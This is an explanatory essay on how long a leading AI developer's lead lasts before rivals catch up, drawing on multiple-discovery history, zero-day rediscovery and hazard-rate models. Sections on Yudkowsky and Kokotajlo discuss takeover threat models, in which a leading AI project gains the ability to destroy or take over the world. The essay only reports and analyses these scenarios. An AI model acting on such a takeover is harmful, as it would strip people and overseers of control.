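# The window before rivals catch up in the race to transformative AI

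## What the window is and what starts it

In the race to build advanced artificial intelligence, the window is the time between one group first having a capability and another group having it. Interest in the window rests on the claim that the first group's lead is temporary. Rivals read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they can find what the first group found. Nobody knows whether that will take weeks or years, so the first group has to decide how to use the time before it knows how much it has.

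The debate is mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution or greater. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most readers imagine something much too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The definition is still loose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it is far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Two careful observers could therefore disagree about when anyone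 first had transformative AI, and so about when the window opened. Narrower capabilities, such as a particular score on a test, are easier to date. Many writers speak instead of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

### Window, lag and lead

The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date, although most measurements cover only released models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Independent development means reaching a capability without using the leader's secrets, model outputs or stolen files. A rival that relies on distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, has not developed the capability independently.

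Discussions of who is ahead often run two quantities together. The lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands today. It concerns the past, and analysts can measure it now. The window concerns the future until it has closed, and only then does anyone know its length for certain. (The lead, a third common term, is simply the advantage of the first group over the next, in months or in capability.)

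The lag and the window differ in length whenever the two sides progress at different rates. Suppose a leader gains 20 points a year on a capability scale, a follower gains 10, and the follower is 10 points behind. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, so the lag is six months. The follower will take twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the window is twelve months.

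A case from the summer of 2026 shows the same split. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat leading American models on many of the benchmarks Moonshot published. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score per model. It scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its announcement, and that the Chinese frontier as a whole, which was improving more slowly, would take 11 months.

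So the lag was about five months, while the forecast window was roughly nine to eleven. Mythos Preview did not affect the lag, because Kimi K3 was nowhere near its level. A leader's most recent jump doesn't change the lag until the follower gets close. The forecast has weaknesses too. It assumes that past slopes continue, and even if they do, the 90 percent band for the Chinese trend runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months.

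### Four places to start the clock

The window could open at any of at least four points: when a developer has the idea, when it proves that the idea works, when it finishes the model internally, or when it releases the model publicly.

The idea is the hardest of these to put a date on, and it rarely belongs to one group. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent "reasoning" model, in September 2024. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by the middle of that year every major lab was already publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. If the window started with the idea, it would have started for everyone at about the same time. Most ideas also fail, so a researcher with a new idea does not yet know whether there is anything for rivals to find.

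The window starts when a group's experiment or training run shows that an idea works. The group then knows it has a limited time before rivals catch up. Its rivals may have had the same hunch for years, but without proof they still have to divide their effort among several hunches, some of which won't work. This usually happens inside a company, without an announcement, so outsiders can seldom date the start of the window.

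Once the model is finished internally, the capability exists and the developer's own staff can use it. Under the definition above, the window opens at this point and closes when a rival has its own finished model, whether or not the rival tells anyone. Public release comes last, but most measurements run from release to release because those dates are known.

The choice of starting point can change the length of the window by more than half a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model had finished training in August 2022, and Cloutier and colleagues put the gap at 218 days, a little over seven months. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older model at the end of November 2022, GPT-4 had already existed inside the company for more than three months. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe it and, according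 to Fortune (2023), fine-tuned it for safety and ease of use.

OpenAI distinguishes an early version of GPT-4 from the one it launched, so the model may not have been fully finished seven months before launch. The launched version had a longer context (the amount of text it could take in at once) and solved some problems better. OpenAI therefore had the launched capability to itself for at most seven months, and probably somewhat less.

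If a rival had released an equal model exactly a year after GPT-4's release, public dates would give a window of twelve months. The real window would be nineteen months if the rival released its model the day it was finished, or twelve if the rival also held its model back for seven months. Release dates measure the window correctly only when both sides wait equally long. scaling01 suspects that American labs wait longer because they test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which might add a month. Cloutier and colleagues found that an open model overtook Claude Opus 4.5 within 4.8 months of its release. A seven-month delay like GPT-4's, on the leader's side only, would more than double that window.

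Releasing a model also changes how fast rivals move. OpenAI hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the wider race. They expected that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it less than GPT-3's would slow the race. OpenAI added that quiet launches have limited effect when a new capability is easy for anyone to try. If the forecasters were right, a release comes partway through the window and shortens the rest of it.

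### Yudkowsky's version of the claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky states the claim starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The fourth of his reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone is that the world cannot simply decide against building it, because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so. "Increasingly weak actors" will then become able to do it with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. He argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, and that removing it would require progress in both hardware and software to stop completely, everywhere.

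The two years are the time until the fifth follower arrives, but the window closes when the first one does. Five arrivals spread evenly over two years would put the first at about five months, close to the "six months later" that recurs in the next few items of the list. But Yudkowsky also writes of a rival arriving after one, two or three years. He gives no data for any of these numbers, so they are best read as a rough indication that the window lasts from months to a few years and that several rivals follow.

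Yudkowsky wrote his other text on the subject, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), in November 2017, and MIRI published it, lightly edited, in May 2022. It sets out what a project would need to build AGI safely. One requirement is "research closure", the ability to keep findings inside a trusted part of the organization when the default is to publish them. Another is enough money, talent and computing power for a lead of a year or more over less cautious projects. For a rating of "adequate", Yudkowsky wants a two-year lead over anyone else.

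He specifies a year because he expects the first AGI project to spend at least that long with a system it cannot yet make safe enough for the one task that matters, preventing anyone else from causing a catastrophe. During that year, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and run the system at full power. He guesses that even a leak of the key ideas alone would let someone else build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labor.

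A six-month figure also appears in this essay. Yudkowsky writes that in organizations where closure is a formality, somebody always objects that another group will probably publish a similar idea six months later. This objection turns the "on the clock" claim into an argument for openness, since secrecy would gain only half a year. He answers that the problem is unwinnable unless some project has a reasonable lead, so the months gained through secrecy are worth having.

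Withholding technical details has since become common, for mixed reasons. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

Researchers can test several parts of the claim. They can pick a capability, date its first appearance and count how many others reach it within two years. They can check whether the computing power it requires falls over time, as the point about weaker actors implies. They can also compare whether advances that companies kept secret stayed exclusive for longer than those they published. Nobody can test in advance whether a capability to destroy the world would spread the way skill at coding or mathematics has. The evidence has to come from lesser capabilities, and researchers can only assume that it applies to the one Yudkowsky has in mind.

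Cloutier and colleagues describe a pattern similar to his, in which one lab jumps ahead and the others work out what it did, replicate it and close the gap. But their study times the first open model to catch up, so it doesn't test the count of five. Some of that catching up also relied on distillation, so we can't infer from it how long rivals would have needed on their own.

### If progress comes in small steps

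The main objection to this account is that there may be no single idea that starts the window. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself. He concludes that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one, and that the worse version will already have transformed the world. On this view, AI advances through many modest improvements made by many groups. Each improvement soon becomes available to everyone, and the leading group is never far ahead. History offers some support for this view, since AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, judges that large jumps in ongoing technological progress are rare.

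The window can start without a sudden jump in progress. Suppose two developers improve at the same steady pace, one four months behind the other. Whatever threshold we pick, such as enough skill to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, the leader will have that capability for four months before the follower does. Small steps in the work can also have a large effect. Engineers enrich uranium a little at a time, but none of it yields a nuclear explosion until there is enough for a bomb. AI Impacts treats such cases separately from jumps in an ongoing curve, because every measure that begins at zero has to leave zero once.

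The reply succeeds, but it gives up the "idea that works" as the start of the window, which now begins when the leader reaches a certain capability. Since no breakthrough marks that date, the leader may reach the threshold without noticing. Each threshold worth caring about also has its own window, and these windows are short when rivals are close behind.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a short window could matter. He reasoned that since the industrial revolution, a 30-year lead would have been enough for one great power to defeat all the others. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project gains the ability to take over the world, even if progress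 is continuous.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of that argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp three seconds apart illustrate the difference. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks dramatically. The wind represents published research. If a leader makes a tenth of its new discoveries in-house and takes the rest from the public stock, its lead in months will dwindle as the whole field speeds up, even if it never leaks a secret. The gradualists' point about shared progress therefore bears mainly on the window's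 length. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 percent of the research that matters at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage.

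## How often discoveries are made twice, and how soon

Rivals can learn a discovery from the leader's publications, but they also make the same discovery on their own, because people with the same knowledge, tools and motives tend to look for the same solutions. In September 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an electronic circuit in a single piece of semiconductor. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor wrote down his own version in January 1959, without having seen Kilby's. Both men knew the physics of the transistor, which Bell Labs had made public. Both worked at companies that already owned the equipment for making transistors and had customers, above all the US military, who wanted circuits with more parts than anyone could reliably wire together by hand.

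Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone just a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1922 paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that no single inventor is essential to it.

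Robert Merton, another sociologist, took this further in 1961. He called such cases "multiples" and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On his view, discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished when he died in 1810, and later scientists made the same discoveries again. Had he published, they would have had no reason to repeat the work, and the discoveries would look like his alone. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had already been pointing out multiples for a century and a half.

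### How much chance can explain

Multiples do not necessarily show that a discovery was inevitable, because they can also arise by chance. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. Several people will reach for some apples and nobody for others, even though every apple is equally likely to be chosen. If the average number of finders per possible discovery is μ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k finders as e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. Price set μ to 1 and compared the result with the 264 multiples that Merton had assembled.

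| Independent finders | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The scale of 1,000 makes the totals agree, so only the shape of the distribution tests the model. The shape fits well up to four finders. Multiples can be common even when many discoveries are missed. In this model, 42 percent of the discoveries made are multiples, yet 37 percent of possible discoveries are never made.

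The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton built a theory of scientific creativity on this idea. He treats chance as the primary cause, while logic, genius and the spirit of the times mainly help or constrain it. Chance and shared conditions are less opposed than the older debate suggests, because the average number of finders depends on how many people have the right knowledge and are looking. This average probably also varies, with some discoveries attracting far more searchers than others. If every apple were equally likely to be picked, chance would produce about one case with six or more finders, but Merton counted eleven, as the last row of the table shows.

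None of this shows how often discoveries are made twice. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous multiple discoveries only prove that such discoveries are possible, because nobody who compiled the lists also counted the discoveries made only once. To estimate the rate, researchers need a complete set of projects, including those that had no rival.

### Proteins, papers and patents

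Records from structural biology help show how often different teams make the same discovery. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a central archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, counted a race whenever two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar structure before any of them could see a competitor's. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent.

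An early start does not guarantee finishing first. In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its experimental data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on March 27, 2013, a week ahead of Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August, nine weeks later.

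The 5 percent leaves out teams that learned they had lost before they could deposit anything, and Hill and Stein also dropped near-ties. Scientists expect far more competition than there is. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent on average, while the rate in the archive's records was 3 percent.

Other counts are lower still. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented first, so when two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Clancy generously assumes that all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 involved true double inventions, which equals 0.02 percent of the 6.3 million successful applications. He also looks at a search for "twin" papers, pairs that later authors habitually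 cite together in the same parenthesis. Michaël Bikard's algorithm found 10,927 such pairs among 29.3 million biomedical papers, about one for every 2,700 papers. But it can only detect a pair if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the papers citing them are available in full. Both figures reflect the difficulty of detecting twins more than their rarity.

If a typical project has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else will publish the same result, then an idea its discoverer abandons has a better than even chance of not being found by anyone else for twenty years. Clancy draws this conclusion only for typical ideas. More scientists pursue a result when they can tell in advance that it will matter. In the Protein Data Bank, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly risk for an important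 idea is 10 percent, the chance that nobody else finds it in twenty years falls to 12 percent.

The Cold War offers a rough check because it kept two large groups of able mathematicians partly apart. Clancy reports that Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When exchanges with Soviet mathematicians became easier, they turned out to have already done a lot of work on such problems. Even good mathematicians who want an answer can go decades without finding what a rival group already has.

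### Secret flaws in software

A group that holds a secret capability is much like a spy agency that has found a flaw in somebody else's software. The agency can use the flaw to break into computers until another party finds it and the software's maker fixes it. A flaw with no public fix is a "zero-day", and code that uses a flaw is an "exploit". In two studies from 2017, researchers tried to measure how long such secrets last.

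*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, draws on more than 200 exploits that a private research group had built up over 14 years. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws these exploits used in the median year, and 0.87 percent in the median 90-day period. Over all 14 years, they disclosed about 40 percent.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 serious flaws reported to four software projects and found that 12.7 percent had been reported independently at least twice. The share was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system. They treated these as yearly rates and disputed RAND's figure.

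The two teams measured different things, though. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws that one skilled group is keeping secret and had chosen for use in operations. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people report the same flaw, including flaws that are easy to find. Some of their matches came from automated testing tools, since people who run similar tools on the same program tend to find the same bugs. Herr and colleagues had also mistaken some of the Chrome testing system's repeat reports for independent ones. Correcting this and other errors lowered their rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

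The studies also tracked vulnerabilities for different lengths of time. Herr and colleagues could see second reports only until the developer released a patch, because after that people have little reason to report the flaw. More than 60 percent of the second reports for Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first. The vulnerabilities RAND studied had no such cutoff and could stay secret for years.

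The choice of summary statistic probably matters too. Ablon and Bogart's headline figure of 5.76 percent is a median across years that varied widely. They also estimated survival times for the 127 exploits with usable dates, and half of those became public within 5.07 years. At a steady rate, that is about 13 percent a year, more than twice the headline figure and close to the rate in *Taking Stock*. Some practitioners would put the rate even higher. Brown, whose company Exodus supplies zero-days to customers such as law enforcement, told Motherboard that the average shelf life of a zero-day was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

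AI appears to have shortened these times since then. Greg KH (2026) wrote in April, in the security mailing list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that maybe a third of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is well above any of the 2017 rates, but it is one developer's impression, and nobody has published an earlier figure for Samba to compare it with. Another contributor to the thread had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project without hearing of any duplicates.

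Controlled tests suggest that how easily other AI models can rediscover a flaw depends heavily on the flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the exact files that contained six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheaper models on flaws that AI systems had already found. All ten models found the same 21 flaws, mostly in JavaScript and PHP programs, and all missed another 11, nine of which were in C, where programmers manage memory by hand. Running a model four times instead of once turned up roughly 12 to 20 more flaws, so how long a flaw stays secret now depends partly on how much others will spend searching for it.

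### Public-key cryptography

The best-documented case of a discovery made both in secret and in public comes from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies and embassies put great effort into distributing keys. In January 1970 James Ellis showed in an internal GCHQ report that sharing a key beforehand was unnecessary in principle, though he had no practical method for avoiding it.

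Clifford Cocks, a recent GCHQ recruit who knew number theory, devised a method of public-key encryption in November 1973, soon after a colleague described the problem to him. The recipient chooses two large primes, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power n, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Anyone who knows p and q can reverse the calculation. An eavesdropper who knows only n would first have to factor it, which no computer of the time could do if the primes were large enough. GCHQ kept the method secret and did not use it.

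In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, worked out his own way for strangers to agree on a key. Whitfield Diffie had the general idea of public keys in 1975, and in November 1976 he and Martin Hellman published it along with a method for agreeing on a key. Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ had written up essentially the same method in August 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the RSA system. It raises the message to a power that the recipient can choose, and Cocks's method is the special case in which that power is n.

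GCHQ's window for a practical system of this kind was a little under three and a half years. Its window for the idea alone was more than four years if it ended with Merkle's work, and almost seven if it ended when Diffie and Hellman published. Researchers working in the open progressed much faster. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while RSA came five months after Diffie and Hellman published their paper.

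The public inventors did not know that they were second. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in December 1997, so for twenty years any list of multiple discoveries would have left it out. Other discoveries that seem to have been made only once may have been made a second time in secret, by a government or a company.

### Races between states

Countries have also raced to develop technologies they all knew were important. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six such races in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Each gap below is the time between the first country's success and the second's.

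| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | US, autumn 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | about 3 |
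| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 60 |

Four of the six gaps are under a year, but several depend on what counts as success. The Soviet device of 1953 drew most of its energy from fission. If only a two-stage hydrogen bomb counts, the Soviet Union followed three years after the United States. The American flight of May 1961 did not reach orbit, and the first American orbital flight came ten months after the Soviet one. If a missile has to fly over intercontinental range to count, the order reverses, because the Soviet Union did this in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States.

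The second country did not always develop the technology independently. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. Both countries also built their early rocket programs partly on German wartime work. For these technologies, the table shows how soon the second country had the capability with help. Independent development would presumably have taken longer.

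### What carries over to AI

The rate of 2 to 5 percent describes ordinary projects, most of which have no competitor, so it doesn't show that a leading AI developer can expect years to itself. Several well-funded companies are openly trying to build the same AI capabilities, which makes the popular proteins and the space race better comparisons. In those cases, rivals were often only weeks or months apart.

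The counts also understate how quickly an AI rival could catch up. They include only cases where two groups find the same protein structure, invention or flaw, but a rival could close the window by reaching the leader's level with a different method. Most of the counts are also meant to exclude imitation, yet AI developers sell access to their models, lose staff to competitors and announce what their systems can do, so a rival seldom has to work entirely alone.

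The large sums of money in AI can both help and hinder rivals in catching up. They fund more attempts, but a finished capability may also require a training run that few can afford. A rival that has the leader's idea may still need months to buy the chips and train the model. A protein team with the right crystals, or a programmer with the right tool, faces no comparable delay.

A leader could still have a long window if it found a method whose importance nobody saw beforehand. Clancy thinks such ideas are the least likely to be discovered twice, because few people are looking for them. The leader might keep such a method to itself for years, as GCHQ did, even while rivals quickly matched everything they knew to aim for. Having many rivals would not guarantee a short window, because companies that train similar models on similar data may overlook the same things, much as all ten models in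 *HoF-Bench* missed the same eleven flaws.

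## The arithmetic of a window of unknown length

A leader that does not know when a rival will arrive can still work out how likely its window is to last a given time if it can estimate the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a rival succeeds, given that none has yet. The rate was about 0.14 a year for the secret exploits in the RAND study. Nobody has measured it for transformative AI, so the examples below use invented rates only to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

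### Four rivals at a known, steady rate

Suppose four rivals are working toward a capability that the leader already has, and each has a hazard rate of 0.25 a year. If they work independently, their rates add up to 1 a year. In any month there is then about a 1 in 12 chance that one of them succeeds, and an 11 in 12 chance that the leader is still alone at the end of it. To stay alone for a year, the leader has to get through twelve such months in a row, and (11/12)^12 is 35 percent. Counting in days instead of months gives 36.7 percent, and with ever smaller steps the figure settles at 36.8 percent. For n rivals who each succeed at rate r per year, the chance that none has succeeded after t years is

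e^(−n × r × t)

where e is a constant, about 2.718.

The mean window under this formula is 1/(n × r), which here is 12 months. The median, which half of all windows exceed, is 0.693/(n × r), or 8.3 months. The mean is longer because a few very long windows raise it. About 22 percent of windows last less than three months, and 5 percent last more than three years. With eight rivals instead of four, the mean falls to 6 months and the median to 4.2.

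Economists have long used this formula to model research races. According to Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, it suits some races well, such as the one the drug company Eli Lilly organized in the 1970s to make synthetic human insulin. The participants thought all four stages of the work were feasible, so only the timing was uncertain.

But a constant rate implies that a rival that has worked on the problem for three years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) modeled a race in which accumulated knowledge raises a firm's chance of success, and found that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

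The formula may also give the wrong chance of a very short window. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) point out that experiments often take a long time to produce results. A new drug, for example, takes a median of 7.3 years from the first human trial to approval. In AI, a rival that has only just found the right method still has to train its model, so it cannot close the window in the first few weeks, but a rival whose training run is almost finished could. The chance of a very short window therefore depends on how many rivals are in each position, which the formula does not include.

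### A rate that rises

The rate could also rise during the window, for instance because chips get cheaper or the leader's methods leak. Suppose the four rivals' combined rate starts at 1 a year and doubles every year. The chance that the leader is still alone after t years then depends on the rate added up over that time, which is (2^t − 1)/0.693. After one year this total is 1.44, compared with 1 at a constant rate, so the chance of staying alone for a year falls from 37 to 24 percent. The median window falls from 8.3 months to about 6.8.

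The chance that the window closes within three months rises only from 22 to 24 percent, because the doubling has had little time to take effect. But the chance that it lasts more than three years drops from 5 percent to about 1 in 24,000.

### When nobody knows the rate

So far we have assumed that the leader knows its rivals' rate, which is unrealistic. Suppose there are 100 leaders, each in a different field. In half of the fields the rivals' combined rate is 1.5 a year, and in the other half it is 0.5, so the average is still 1. After three years about 12 of the 100 leaders are still alone, compared with 5 if every field had a rate of exactly 1. Nearly all of the 12 are in the slow fields. A leader that doesn't know which kind of field it is in should therefore assign long windows a higher probability than the average rate suggests.

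In practice the rate could take many values, and statisticians often describe such uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which spreads probability over all positive numbers. It has two parameters, a shape a and a second parameter b, which is in years here, and the average rate is a/b. Take a shape of 2 and a b of 2 years. The average rate is then 1 a year, as before, but there is roughly a 1 in 4 chance that the true rate is below 0.5 and a 1 in 11 chance that it is above 2. Averaging the earlier formula over all these possible rates gives the chance that the leader is still alone after t years:

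(2/(2 + t))^2

The median window is now 9.9 months, not much longer than the 8.3 months for a known rate of 1. The chance of a window under three months is about the same, at 21 percent, but the chance of one over three years rises from 5 to 16 percent. The mean window doubles to 24 months, but three out of four windows are shorter than that, so a leader that planned around the mean would usually run out of time.

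The same arithmetic appears in research on how people value delayed rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender who is unsure how likely a debtor is to default. The lender should weight each possible hazard rate by its probability, and the result can be a curve of the form 1/(1 + k × t), which falls more and more slowly. For the window, k is the average rate at which rivals catch up. If k is 1 a year, the median window is 12 months and the chance that it lasts more than three years is 25 percent. This curve results when the possible rates follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 1, so it represents a leader that knows even less about the rate. The estimated chance of a long window therefore depends heavily on how uncertain the leader is, and there is little data on how uncertain it should be.

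### Rivals who face the same obstacles

The first formula treats the rivals' efforts as independent, but AI developers rely on the same chips, papers and researchers. A chip shortage delays all of them, and a useful paper speeds all of them up. Staff who move between companies take their methods, and probably their blind spots, with them.

Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, build this into a model of a race between two firms. Each firm's hazard rate depends partly on its own efficiency and partly on how promising the shared project is, which neither firm knows. They mention the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s, in which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European research program ESPRIT tried to build massively parallel machines. The teams gave up in the early 1990s, after the few machines they produced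 failed commercially. If each team had had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that all four would fail would have been only 6 percent. Since they were relying on the same idea, the real chance that all four would fail was presumably much higher.

The gamma example above assumes that the unknown part is common to all four rivals, so if one is slow, all are slow. If each rival instead had its own unknown rate, with the same average and uncertainty, the chance of a window over three years would halve, from 16 to 8 percent, because all four would be unlikely to be slow at once.

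Additional rivals also shorten the window less when they all face the same difficulty. With eight rivals at a known rate of 0.25 a year each, the chance that the window lasts more than three years is 1 in 400. If the rate is unknown but the same for all eight, the chance is 1 in 16.

In the extreme case, all four rivals depend on the same outside event, such as the publication of a missing method, and succeed on the same day. They then count as a single rival with a rate of 0.25 a year, so the mean window is four years instead of one.

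### What a year of silence shows

Suppose a year has passed and no rival has appeared. If the leader knew that the rate was 1 a year, its median remaining window would still be 8.3 months. If it didn't know the rate, a year without a rival is evidence that the rate is low. Of the 100 leaders described earlier, about 41 are still alone after a year, and 30 of these are in slow fields. A leader that started with even odds of being in a slow field should now put the chance at 73 percent.

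With a gamma distribution, each year in which no rival catches up adds one year to b. After one such year, b is 3, so the average rate falls from 1 a year to 0.67 and the median remaining window rises from 9.9 months to about 15. The rivals' speed stays the same in this example, but the leader now has reason to think they are slower than it first estimated.

Silence is more informative when more rivals are trying. In the example with a common unknown rate, a year of silence from four rivals lowers the estimated rate of each by a third, while a year of silence from eight halves it. Hussain finds a similar effect among firms that do not know whether an innovation is possible. The more firms there are, the faster they become pessimistic, and if their number were unlimited, they would give up almost at once.

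Silence can reassure a leader in this way only if the rate is not rising. The table shows what happens if the rate rises. In every row, the four rivals' combined rate starts at 1 a year or, where the starting rate is unknown, at an average of 1 a year.

| Combined rate | Median window | Under 3 months | Over 3 years | Median time left after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and steady | 8.3 months | 22% | 5% | 8.3 months |
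| Known, doubles every year | 6.8 months | 24% | under 0.01% | 3.7 months |
| Unknown, separate for each rival | 8.7 months | 22% | 8% | 9.8 months |
| Unknown, common to all | 9.9 months | 21% | 16% | 14.9 months |
| Unknown, common to all, doubles every year | 7.9 months | 23% | 3% | 7.0 months |

In the last row, a year of silence still suggests that the rivals started out slow, but their rate has doubled in the meantime, so the median time left is slightly shorter than it was at the start. A leader that mistook this case for the one in the row above would expect about fifteen months when it should expect seven. To distinguish the two cases, the leader needs evidence beyond the silence, such as whether its rivals are buying more chips or whether their released models are improving faster.

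### Rivals who keep quiet

The leader also has to be sure it would notice a rival's success. A company "may fall behind without even noticing it", as *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) puts it. For months after the window has closed, the leader may still believe it is alone.

Suppose every rival waits seven months before revealing a success, roughly the delay between GPT-4's training and its release. A year of silence then shows only that nobody had succeeded in the first five months. In the gamma example with a steady rate, the chance that a rival has the capability by the end of that year is 35 percent. With a delay of six weeks, the chance is about 7.5 percent. If two of the four rivals would announce a success immediately and the other two never would, it is 31 percent.

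An early version of Claude Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

Companies often keep their technology secret. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial research labs, in which firms typically relied on secrecy and lead time to protect profits from their inventions. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only 20 percent expected a public release. One participant thought companies would sell only weaker models distilled from the best one, in which case even a release would understate what the company has.

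Companies could also hold models back because they worry the models are unsafe. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that employees of both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. If a developer withholds a model for this reason, its competitors may take its silence as a sign that it is behind.

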